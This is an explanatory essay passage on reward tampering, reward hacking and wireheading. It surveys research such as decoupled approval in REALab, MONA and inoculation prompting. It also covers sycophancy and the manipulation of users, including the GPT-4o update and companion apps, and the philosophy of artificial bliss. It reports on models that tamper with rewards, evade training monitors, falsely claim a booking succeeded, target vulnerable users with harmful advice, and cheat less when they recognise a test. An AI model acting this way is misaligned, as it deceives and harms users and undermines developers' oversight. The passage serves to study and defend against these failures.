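*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea of feedback from elsewhere into a training method for neural networks. A supervisor gives each action an approval score that takes its long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise the next score. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and training uses only that score.

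Suppose a robot can either clean, which its supervisor scores 1, or press a button that adds 10 to the next score, which the supervisor scores 0. If the robot gets feedback on the action it takes, cleaning earns 1 and pressing earns 10, so it learns to press. Under decoupling, the robot asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If it presses the button half the time, questions about cleaning get 1 or 11, an average of 6, and questions about pressing get 0 or 10, an average of 5. The button raises both averages equally, so cleaning still scores higher and training makes it more likely.

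Uesato and colleagues prove that this method works if tampering shifts all the answers by the same amount. Their proof doesn't cover actions they call "self-aggrandizing", which raise the score specifically for questions about themselves. They consider the assumption too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method can work without it. The method also requires the supervisor to judge actions whose results nobody will see.

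Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering. REALab stores the reward in the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw like any other object. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then unlocks a door to reach a large one worth 10, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues recorded tampering whenever the stored reward differed from the correct one by more than 10.

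| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
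| Reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning and policy gradients are two standard families of learning algorithm. The last row is a baseline, since an agent with nothing to gain from the blocks still disturbs them occasionally. With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to that level.

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary reward with approval, even without decoupling. Agents trained on approval of the action they took didn't seek out the blocks, but exploited them when collecting apples brought them close. The comparison with ordinary reward somewhat favors approval, because the simulated supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. Training also took about 100 million steps, far more than any person could supervise. The comparison between ordinary and decoupled approval is fairer because both used the same supervisor.

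Uesato and colleagues found that penalising detected tampering failed. Their detector ended 98 per cent of episodes when they tried it on a separate tampering agent, but an agent trained against the detector eventually learned to tamper without setting it off. They therefore recommend combining detection with a method that doesn't reward undetected tampering.

### Short horizons, limits and imitation

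Approval-based training also shortens the agent's horizon. An agent that counts only immediate reward has no reason to spend time preparing to tamper, as with the robot that would have to stop work for ten steps. The drawback is that it has no reason to prepare for anything else either. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) restore foresight by having an overseer reward each step for how useful it seems likely to be later. The overseer must not wait to see the actual outcome, because rewarding outcomes that the agent can manipulate would bring back the incentive to tamper.

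In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded the tests partly for how well the later code did on them, produced tests that were correct but trivial. The code scored well on these tests and badly on a separate set of good ones. The model trained with MONA had lower measured reward but did much better on the good tests. In a gridworld, ordinary training taught an agent to obstruct a camera's view so that it could score twice with its blocks, while training with MONA did not.

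MONA can't prevent a model from earning undeserved reward with a single action, so the model could still learn to flatter its rater. The model may also miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they judge the risks from those systems too limited to justify this loss.

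Capping reward removes the incentive to risk everything for an enormous reward, but Metoyer's agents ignored their task for a reward that could never exceed 0.75. A cap can also remove the incentive to do better work once the agent reaches it.

Imitation avoids reward altogether. In REALab, agents that copied a competent demonstrator, using demonstrations they couldn't corrupt, tampered in 8 per cent of episodes and had a return of 14.0, close to the baseline. When the demonstrations came through the movable blocks, the agents did significantly worse, which Uesato and colleagues attribute largely to how they built the blocks. A pure imitator has no incentive to outperform its demonstrator, and standard imitation training treats trivial and disastrous mistakes alike.

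Developers already use a partial form of imitation, the KL penalty, which keeps a language model close to the one it started from. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested it on school mathematics problems, with a small language model as the judge. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while the proportion of correct answers peaked early. Both the KL penalty and a penalty that steers training away from settings where small changes have large effects prevented the worst of this, but the second led to better final performance.

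### What developers do with language models

The simplest precaution is to prevent the model from changing its grader. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a model write access to its own tests to study reward hacking, but notes that removing such access is generally simpler than altering the model's internal workings. *Countdown-Code* also makes its test file editable for research, not as a recommended design.

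*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on its language model, describes a more elaborate routine. After the model cheated on software repair tasks in early experiments, the developers turned those cases into training examples. They also built a "hack agent" to search each training environment for weaknesses, tightened access and cleaned up leaks, and repeated the search until the agent found nothing that worked. They kept auditing the environments during training. This is a sensible way to find faults before the model does, but a stronger model may find faults that the hack agent missed.

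Monitoring deals with hacks that remain possible. A second model, or a detector that reads the first model's internal activity, flags suspicious episodes, and the developers penalise or discard them. This carries the same risk that appeared in REALab. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to evade a monitor during training, though redesigning the intervention reduced the problem. The model also hacked less when the training problems were easier, with or without a monitor.

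*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalties and filtering nearly eliminated the hacking that a monitor could detect, but left high rates of hacking that it missed. The paper's alternative lets the model learn to hack but directs that learning into a separate component, which the researchers then remove. In six toy environments, this reduced hacking more than any other method they tried. The model had only 135 million parameters, so it is still unclear whether hacking can be separated from the rest of what a large model learns.

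Developers also try to keep a model's written reasoning away from the reward function, since rewarding harmless-looking reasoning could teach the model to hide its plans instead of changing them. This precaution can fail by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical fault had exposed about 8 per cent of the written reasoning to the reward function. The fault went unnoticed for a long time and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

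Another method, *inoculation prompting*, leaves the incentive in place but changes what the model learns from it. The training instructions permit or request the hack, as did the prompt that kept Jose and Stastny's models from misbehaving more widely. Developers later remove these instructions. If cheating counts as following instructions, rewarding it should strengthen obedience more than dishonesty. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a range of such instructions. One is a request to hack at every opportunity to help researchers test their environments, another states only that the solution must pass the grading script, and the strictest is a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat.

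*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model only on examples of reward hacking. When the training included an instruction that encouraged the hack, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, it also did better than it had before the training. In number puzzles used by Khalifa and colleagues, two models cheated nearly every time with the instruction and almost never once it was removed.

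Other results from reinforcement learning are less encouraging. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained this way still hacked between 23 and 45 per cent of coding tasks on average, depending on the instructions at test time. The paper proposes an additional penalty during training, which cut the rate to nearly zero and kept most of the gain in accuracy. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also describes the protection in reinforcement learning as partial. It notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

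Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview covers monitoring during training and separate tests for reward hacking. The summary *Reward Hacking* reports that on programming problems with no honest solution, Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 per cent of the time, or 20 per cent when told not to. Opus 4.6 hacked 45 per cent of the time, or 37.5 per cent when told not to. On impossible tasks that required using a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview hacked 13.3 per cent of the time without that instruction and 3.8 per cent with it, while Opus 4.6 hacked 24 per cent of the time without it and 31.6 per cent with it. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which change in training explains Mythos Preview's lower rates.

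The trend toward less cheating seems to have continued. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives tentative results from an unfinished benchmark on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and the next-best model, Opus 5.5, about 30 per cent.

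But some of the improvement may come from the model recognising when it is being tested. In one environment, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, its predecessor's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. On an ordinary programming benchmark with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

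## AI that maximises human pleasure or approval

Many graders are people, who can also be weak graders. An AI that gets reward when people are happy, approving or attentive can earn it by improving their lives. It can also trigger these responses directly, with flattery, compulsive entertainment, drugs or electrodes. Hyperporn, in the sense of content that an AI makes for people, is another such method. In these cases, the AI's own reward function still works normally, and the AI stimulates the reward mechanism in a person's brain.

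The argument that an AI would end up doing this has five premises.

1. The AI's reward or goal depends on a measure of people's happiness, approval or attention.
2. Some way of stimulating people raises the measure without giving them what the designers wanted it to stand for.
3. Stimulating people raises the measure more cheaply than helping them does.
4. The AI can find this out, by planning or by trial and error.
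5. Nobody stops it in time.

Whether an AI stimulates people's brains or helps them in ordinary ways may depend on which is cheaper. Suppose an AI has to raise people's happiness on a scale from 0 to 10, and most people start at 6. Better housing and medical care cost 10,000 dollars for each extra point. An implant that holds a person at 10 costs 40,000 dollars, which is within the range that Alexey Turchin, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, gives for deep brain stimulation. For someone who starts at 6, the implant also costs 10,000 dollars per point, so the AI has no preference. If surgery gets cheaper, or if ordinary help gets more expensive as the easy improvements run out, the AI switches to implants without any change to its goal.

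An AI that maximises human pleasure might be harder to stop than a robot that has seized control of its own reward, because people who enjoy the stimulation may defend the AI. A cleaning robot that seized its reward would have to hold off an owner who still wanted a clean floor.

### A superintelligence, a product and a market

In the most extreme version of the argument, someone tells a superintelligence to make people happy. Turchin suggests that a faulty "Friendly" AI, one meant to be safe and benevolent, could wirehead everybody because it concluded that people really want constant bliss. People might also end up wireheaded without a fault in the AI, by repeatedly asking it to make their situation a little more pleasant.

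This version of the failure requires an AI whose goal is about people. According to the Lebowski argument, an AI whose only goal was to increase its reward counter could rewrite the counter and leave human brains alone. Experiments in which models pursue reward for its own sake therefore give this version little support. The argument for it depends on human happiness being hard to define.

A product trained on ratings or time spent can learn to please users without a theory of happiness or a plan. If users press the thumbs-up button more often after flattery, training makes flattery more likely. The designers wanted the button to mean that an answer was good, so this is a failure of the reward, as it is when a superintelligence maximises bliss instead of good lives.

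A market can produce the same result without a misaligned AI. A company may ask its AI to make whatever customers will pay for, and get exactly that. If the customers then neglect their jobs and families, the AI has still done its intended task. A more accurate reward function wouldn't help, and it might make things worse because the AI would meet the demand more precisely.

Compulsive use of an app is reward hacking if its designers treat time spent as a sign of satisfaction. If they want the time itself because they sell advertising, the AI is doing what they intended.

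### Models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a product learns from its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations.

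Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Acting as a therapist, the model learned to encourage simulated users who said they badly wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, because they gave it good ratings for supporting them. In a ticket-booking task, the booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In a third task, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the model's later replies more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

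In the terms used for machines, encouraging a user who already wants encouragement is ordinary reward hacking, and persuading someone to smoke is feedback tampering. The false booking is more like input tampering, with a person in place of the reward function.

Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of the therapy task in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded the chatbot for this. These users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage drug use in these users and to give everyone else sound advice.

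Such a small group matters because a model can earn more reward by treating it differently. Suppose that 98 of every 100 users give 1 point for sound advice and −1 for encouragement, while the other two do the reverse. Sound advice for everyone earns 98 − 2 = 96 points, and encouragement for everyone earns −96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it rewards earns 100. Targeting the vulnerable users gains only four points, but it loses none with the others, so training does not discourage it.

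A developer could easily miss this. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful therapy, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data, though it improved the test scores. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

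When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, so a monitor would have detected few malicious intentions.

No real people took part in the experiment. Williams and colleagues call the smoking setup unrealistic, and the largest model they tested had only 27 billion parameters. They argue that the results matter if a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. That assumption is modest, and the models also targeted susceptible users when nothing in the descriptions marked them as gullible. But a developer's main reward might outweigh the small gain from targeting these users, and the experiment doesn't show how strong that reward would need to be.

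### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally came close to running this experiment on real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, much more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

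The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. In some cases, the model's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse. Because several changes were released at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

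Automated evaluations before release had found no problems, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update anyway. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had gone into the reward, so it could confirm that training had raised the ratings but couldn't reveal that higher ratings no longer meant better answers. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over the model's behaviour even if users in such trials prefer the new version.

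OpenAI noticed the update's flattery within days, which is encouraging, but a great many users could see it. If the update had flattered only the most dependent 2 per cent of users, complaints might have been rare and easy to dismiss.

### Companions and sexual content

Companion apps offer something closer to hyperporn for people, since many users want affection from them rather than answers. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented personalities. They reached 439 of them again about a year later, and 108 of these had stopped using it. The heaviest users at the start were more likely to continue, and also tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more.

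People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Both links were weak. Users whose involvement was one standard deviation above average spent about 0.15 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less time with people went with about 0.15 standard deviations lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a drop in wellbeing of only about 0.02 standard deviations through reduced time with people. Zhang and colleagues found no significant remaining link between chatbots and wellbeing after accounting for time with people.

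The study can't establish causation. Its figures for chatbot use and time with people both come from the second survey, so some users may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends. Only 37 per cent of the original group answered the second survey, and they may differ from those who didn't.

Experiments that assign people to a chatbot at random avoid the first of these problems. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after it ended, the word games were found to be more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that companions are addictive for everybody, but it is weak evidence about the people who seek them out, since the participants did not choose their activity. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose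 and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that also varied the chatbot itself. Researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it encourage or discourage a relationship with the user, at several strengths, and followed people over 20 daily sessions. This kind of design can separate the effect of a chatbot's clingy behaviour from that of the user's loneliness.

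Some companion apps already pressure users to stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises an audit in which five of six major apps responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation. They made users feel guilty, hinted at what they would miss, or role-played physically holding them back. These tactics kept people talking for longer. The audit doesn't settle whether the apps learned this from a reward for engagement or their makers asked for it, so it could be evidence for either the product or the market version.

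The evidence on AI-generated sexual content is much thinner. InsideHook's *How Will AI Porn Affect Real, Human Sex Lives?* (2026) cites a study in which 25 per cent of regular users of AI companions reported less interest in real romantic and sexual relationships. In a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American think tank, one in four young adults and over a third of heavy pornography users could imagine AI replacing such relationships. Neither finding shows that AI reduced people's interest in each other. People who had already lost interest might be more likely to use a companion, and those who can imagine a replacement might not choose one.

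InsideHook also quotes Noelle Perdue, a historian of pornography and former producer, who expects people to get bored with AI pornography. Perdue says that the generated women look much alike, and that a partner who can't reject you can't choose you either. Better generators might fix the sameness, but the lack of a real choice is harder to fix unless users come to believe that the machine can choose them.

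In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that verified adults would soon have access to erotica in ChatGPT (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* gives December 2025 as the original launch date. After several delays, OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely in March 2026. According to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), OpenAI wanted long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. Some employees had doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission, and investors thought the risk to its reputation too great for the likely profit. In early September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

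But one company's decision has limited influence on a market. According to InsideHook, people already use other tools to make sexual content to order, and some performers have created AI versions of themselves.

### A stimulus for every drive

Dan Faggella, founder of the AI research firm Emerj, expects generated stimuli to spread well beyond sex. Faggella starts with the Australian jewel beetle, whose males tried to mate with brown beer bottles because the bottles had the colour and texture of a female. People already live among such supernormal stimuli, and Faggella predicts what AI and virtual reality will add for each human drive.

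| Drive | Present product | Predicted product |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual desire | Online video | A virtual partner whose body, voice and personality change with the user's arousal |
| Novelty | Social media | An endless feed of scenes generated for one viewer |
| Achievement | Video games | A world in which anyone can be president, with AI characters to applaud |
| Community | Little that satisfies it | A group of AI friends with no aims except to enrich the user's life |
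| Romantic love | Little that satisfies it | A supportive partner who never leaves or cheats |

Today's entertainment often fails to produce the feeling we want. A programme bores us, or music doesn't help us sleep. Faggella thinks personalised stimuli will eventually produce whatever feeling a user wants, whenever the user wants it, and calls this "closing the human reward circuit". Most people would then live mainly in virtual worlds and contribute little outside them, and power would pass to whoever ran the computers. His eventual remedy is to alter human drives, perhaps through brain implants, so that people would want to do productive work.

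Faggella's figures for present products are less alarming than the forecast. About 17 per cent of pornography users are compulsive, and 7 to 12 per cent of teenagers have a disordered relationship with games. Most users therefore keep some control over their use, and Faggella has to assume that better versions will overcome whatever now protects them. The writer Nir Eyal, whom Faggella interviewed, doubts that companies would let things go that far. Eyal argues that Apple and Google added tools to help people use their products less because customers prefer products with such tools, much as carmakers fitted seat belts 17 years before the law required them. Customer preference is a weaker safeguard for people who are already hooked, because they are less able to step back and compare products.

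Faggella also assumes that the stimuli will satisfy people. But Robinson and Berridge's work on wanting and liking suggests that people can want something without liking it. An AI trained on time spent gets reward when people keep watching, whether or not they enjoy it, so it might make hyperporn that people badly want but hardly like. Training on ratings would put more weight on liking, but ratings can be dishonest or short-sighted too, as the GPT-4o update showed.

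### Turchin's case for a danger to civilisation

Turchin and a co-author consider all methods of stimulating the brain, including drugs, implants and AI entertainment. They observe that people keep inventing more of these methods, and that the methods are getting stronger and cheaper. Societies have adapted to earlier ones by banning them or by building milder forms into ordinary life, as the French did with wine. But if many powerful methods arrived within a few years, people might stop having children, working and looking after themselves before new customs and laws could develop.

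A method of producing pleasure would need an unusual combination of properties to threaten a whole civilisation. It would have to be easy to use, and knowledge of it would have to spread easily, so that police couldn't cut off the supply. It would also have to seem harmless at first, draw users towards higher doses, and give them a reason to recruit others. Its damage would have to come slowly enough that millions of people started before anyone recognised it, but too fast for society to adjust. One of Turchin's examples is a gut bacterium engineered to make a euphoric drug, whose carriers would be happy to pass it on. An AI-generated stimulus could also have several of these properties, since people can copy a file more easily than a drug, and an AI could tailor the stimulus to each user.

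The evidence that intense stimulation kills comes mostly from drugs. Turchin cites a 1976 experiment in which most monkeys with nearly unlimited access to cocaine or certain amphetamines died within five days, some of overdoses and others of starvation. Turchin accepts that stimulation without drugs would carry less risk of overdose and would not inevitably lead to starvation.

Turchin concludes that reward stimulation alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction, because everyone would have to succumb at about the same time. Many people avoid opiates even when they are available, and people who resisted would have more descendants. A variety of artificial pleasures might even protect us, since someone who moves between many of them lives more like an ordinary person than like a rat pressing a lever. The danger is that widespread addiction could combine with other problems to make a society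 collapse, and that the collapse could later lead to extinction. Every step adds uncertainty, however, and none of the past addictions that Turchin describes brought down a whole civilisation.

### The experience machine

Some philosophers wouldn't regard a world of artificial bliss as a failure. *Hedonists* about wellbeing hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering, and that nothing else matters for its own sake. The best-known argument against them comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experience you want. You float in a tank with electrodes in your brain and believe you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences beforehand and come out every two years to choose again. Other people can use the machine too, so you needn't stay outside to look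 after them.

If only experience mattered, you would have no reason to refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine, but he expects most of us to refuse. He thinks we want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them, and we want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. He also thinks we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

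A hedonist can answer that the refusal reflects our habits and fears more than what is good for us. We might worry that the machine would break down, despite Nozick's assurance that it won't, or we might prefer the life we know. To test the second explanation, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. In a version that gave them no particular reason to prefer either life, close to half chose to stay. Attachment to the familiar therefore seems to explain some of the resistance to Nozick's machine, but probably not all of it, since about half were willing to give up everything they knew for something real.

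The essay *Wireheading Done Right* defends engineered bliss as a practical project but accepts that present methods are bad. Drugs have less effect with each use, and coming off them brings the opposite state, such as anxiety after a calming drug. Electrodes seem to avoid both problems, but some people who have them neglect food, sleep and their families. Stimulants can narrow a person's interests to the present until saving for old age seems like a favour to a stranger. The essay proposes combining psychological, chemical, electrical and genetic methods so that people feel much better and can still run their lives. Turchin also sees merit in engineered bliss, and suggests aiming for a pleasure that peaks at a moderate dose, so that taking more would feel worse.

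If the hedonists are right, a superintelligence that gave everyone lasting bliss might be doing what its designers should have wanted. Hedonists could still reasonably object to most of the products and markets described here, because a thumbs-up or an hour of attention isn't the same as pleasure. Nozick's critics and defenders also both assume that people choose whether to enter the machine, but a happiness-maximising AI need not give them that choice. Nozick's visitors come out every two years and can choose not to go back. An AI scored on their happiness would lose points whenever somebody left, so it would have a reason to stop people leaving, or to make sure they never wanted to.

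## Wireheading and hyperporn in public debate about AI risk

Novelists and scientists had been imagining artificial bliss for decades by the time Nozick published his experience machine thought experiment in 1974. When AI researchers later adopted the word wireheading, it already had associations with addiction, stupor and death. Some of these associations help explain how a machine trained by reward can fail, but others are misleading.

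### From laboratory to headline

The early animal experiments became more dramatic as people retold them. Besides the rumour that Olds's rats had starved, The Next Web recounts one that a dolphin left in a pool with its switch connected had "delighted himself to death after an all-night orgy of pleasure". The dolphin actually died of a seizure, probably because the experimenter had hammered in the electrode. J. C. Lilly, the scientist responsible, also reported in 1961 that a monkey had grown overweight because it did little except pull its lever, which doesn't fit the popular belief that wireheads starve.

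By 1963 the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov was worrying about an "addiction to end all addictions". Journalists writing about AI later compared wireheading to addiction, as did researchers. For example, Yampolskiy's (2015) chapter in *Artificial Superintelligence* is titled "Wireheading, Addiction, and Mental Illness in Machines".

The comparison with addiction helps explain how a reward maximiser could understand the intended task and still ignore it, much as an addict may know that a drug is ruining their health and still take it. Addicts often build up a tolerance, though, so the same dose does less, whereas a machine that sets its reward to 1 gets 1 every time. Addicts also have cravings, but we don't need to assume a craving to explain why a program picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

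In 2021, The Next Web ran an article by Anders Sandberg and Thomas Moynihan under a headline about "reward junkies". Sandberg has a background in computational neuroscience and works on AI safety, and Moynihan studies how people in the past thought about the future. They begin with Olds's rat and the racing boat in CoastRunners, and use "wireheading" for what the two have in common. Each kept repeating one behavior, but the boat was only hacking its reward.

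The article adds that in such cases the pursuit of reward becomes an end in itself. The boat's laps don't show this, because it could have been circling merely out of habit. If the targets in the lagoon had stopped reappearing, a boat acting out of habit would have kept circling, while one pursuing points would have left to look for more.

Sandberg and Moynihan are more careful about superintelligence. They warn that an AI "super-junkie" might not be in a stupor, and they report Nick Bostrom's conjecture that it would devote its abilities to protecting its source of reward. They still describe such an AI as blissful, but an AI that protected its reward this way would be just as worrying if it felt nothing.

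### The word hyperporn

The term "hyperporn" has no established author, date or definition. Researchers who study such stimuli use other names, such as "supernormal stimuli" and "euphorics". The idea is much older than the word, and The Next Web describes several early versions.

| Date | Device or stimulus | Whose reward mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | Olaf Stapledon's "skullcaps", which produce illusory ecstasies | People's |
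| 1964 | Stanisław Lem's virtual pleasure worlds | Those of whole civilisations |
| 1969 | Larry Niven's droud | People's |
| 1975 | A philosophy paper's "super-pleasure helmet" | People's |
| 2011 | Ring and Orseau's delusion box | An artificial agent's |
| 2026 | Euphoric images | A language model's, if its preferences count as a reward mechanism |

The skullcap and the droud stimulate the brain directly, so they are closer to Olds's electrode than to hyperporn. Lem's virtual worlds resemble hyperporn more because they work through the senses. Machines appear only in the last two rows, which may be one reason a newcomer is likely to assume that hyperporn means content for people.

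The "porn" in "hyperporn" suggests sex, although people also use the word loosely for anything that offers an easy thrill, such as glossy pictures of food. The images that language models preferred looked like noise to a person.

The bigger problem is that "an AI that makes hyperporn" could mean an AI that shows it to its own camera or one that entertains a customer with it. In the first case, developers may lose control of the AI. In the second, the customer may be harmed while the developers stay fully in control. Banning erotic chatbots would not stop an AI from feeding its own camera, and a tamper-proof reward function would not protect the customer.

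Public discussion often merges wireheading and hyperporn. The conservative Institute for Family Studies asked young adults whether AI could replace romantic partners, a question about harm to users. AISafety.info's introduction for beginners covers both an AI that seizes its own reward and an AI that drugs people. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) uses "reward hacking" for what games and social networks do to their users. In that sense, the hacked reward is the player's, and the game may be working as intended by its makers, who can switch it off whenever they like.

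The two dangers can still be connected, for instance if users defend an AI that somebody is trying to switch off. But a writer who moves from compulsive scrolling to human extinction needs to explain how one could lead to the other, not just use the same word for both.

### People pacified by machines

The Austrian writer Herbert W. Franke published *The Orchid Cage* in 1963. In The Next Web's summary of the novel, people have built intelligent machines to make humans as happy as possible. The machines remove every organ that isn't needed for this, since many body parts only cause pain. In the end, all that remains of humanity is pleasure centres without bodies, feeling the same bliss all the time.

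Franke's machines faithfully carry out their goal without altering it, so they aren't wireheading, and the fault is in what their makers asked for. In AI terms, this is specification gaming that works by stimulating people's reward mechanisms. The novel shows clearly how a machine could destroy nearly everything people care about without malice or any mistake in its work, but it has little to do with whether a trained AI would tamper with its reward.

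The 1975 philosophy paper describes warehouses full of people lying on cots in "pleasure helmets". Most of us would say that this leaves our deeper needs unmet, so the paper adds a super-pleasure helmet that can also simulate meaningful experiences, such as writing a symphony or meeting God. It concludes that this is unobjectionable because "perfect seeming is the same as being". Nozick had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. Neither work was about AI, but which one people agree with affects whether they would see a world like Franke's as a disaster or as a crude first attempt at something good.

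The fear that comfort will ruin humanity is older than any of these devices. The Victorian biologist Ray Lankester was struck by *Sacculina*, a parasitic barnacle that starts life with a head and a segmented body, then attaches itself to a host and turns into a shapeless blob that lives off the host's food. Lankester wondered whether people in industrial countries were becoming "intellectual barnacles". The satirist Samuel Butler had already suggested that humans were turning into parasites on their own machines.

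Sandberg and Moynihan sensibly conclude from this history that when an idea is this old and keeps coming back, we should suspect it is a preconception rather than a conclusion from evidence. People have made much the same prediction about factories, drugs and television, and civilisation has survived all three. This is a reason to be less confident about the next prediction, though a much stronger stimulus could still be more harmful.

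Lankester's barnacle also declines differently from a wirehead. It loses its organs because the host does the work, and this doesn't require intense pleasure. The worry that people will stop thinking because an AI thinks for them is about this kind of decline, and making AI less enjoyable would not do much to prevent it.

### The silence of the universe

Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, and some writers have suggested that this is because advanced species entertain themselves to death. Lem (1964) connected Olds's rats with cinema, pornography and Disneyland, and conjectured that civilisations might seal themselves inside virtual worlds. At a 1971 conference on the search for extraterrestrials, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed that civilisations turn to meditation and drugs instead of spreading outward. The Next Web reproduces an illustration from a 2014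 journal article with the suggestion that intelligent species get fat and spend so much on health care that they can't afford space travel.

All of these are about living beings who stimulate or overfeed themselves. They don't involve an AI with a reward signal. They also need almost every civilisation to give in. Suppose there have been 1,000 of them, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of losing interest in the outside world. We should still expect about ten to escape, and the chance that none did is

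$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about 1 in 23,000. Only one would have to spread widely for us to have some hope of noticing it. The explanation works better if civilisations are rare, but then there is less silence to explain.

Wireheaded machines might make it harder to explain why astronomers have found no signs of alien civilizations. If an AI guarded its reward as Cohen and colleagues describe, it would gather energy on a huge scale, and astronomers might be able to see the results. The lack of any such signs is therefore some evidence that AIs of that kind haven't spread near us. It is equally consistent with idle machines and with nobody ever having built one.

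### The warning and the reassurance

In 2015 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published one of the best-known popular warnings about wireheading, a Slate Star Codex post about an AI that is supposed to cure cancer but devours civilisation. He aimed to answer the many readers who accepted that AI might one day be dangerous but thought it was far too early to do anything useful about it. He offered wireheading as the first of three problems that researchers could start on immediately.

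That part of the argument has held up well. Over the next six years, Everitt, Hutter and others produced definitions, proofs and test environments for reward tampering, although no machine at the time could have done what the cancer story describes.

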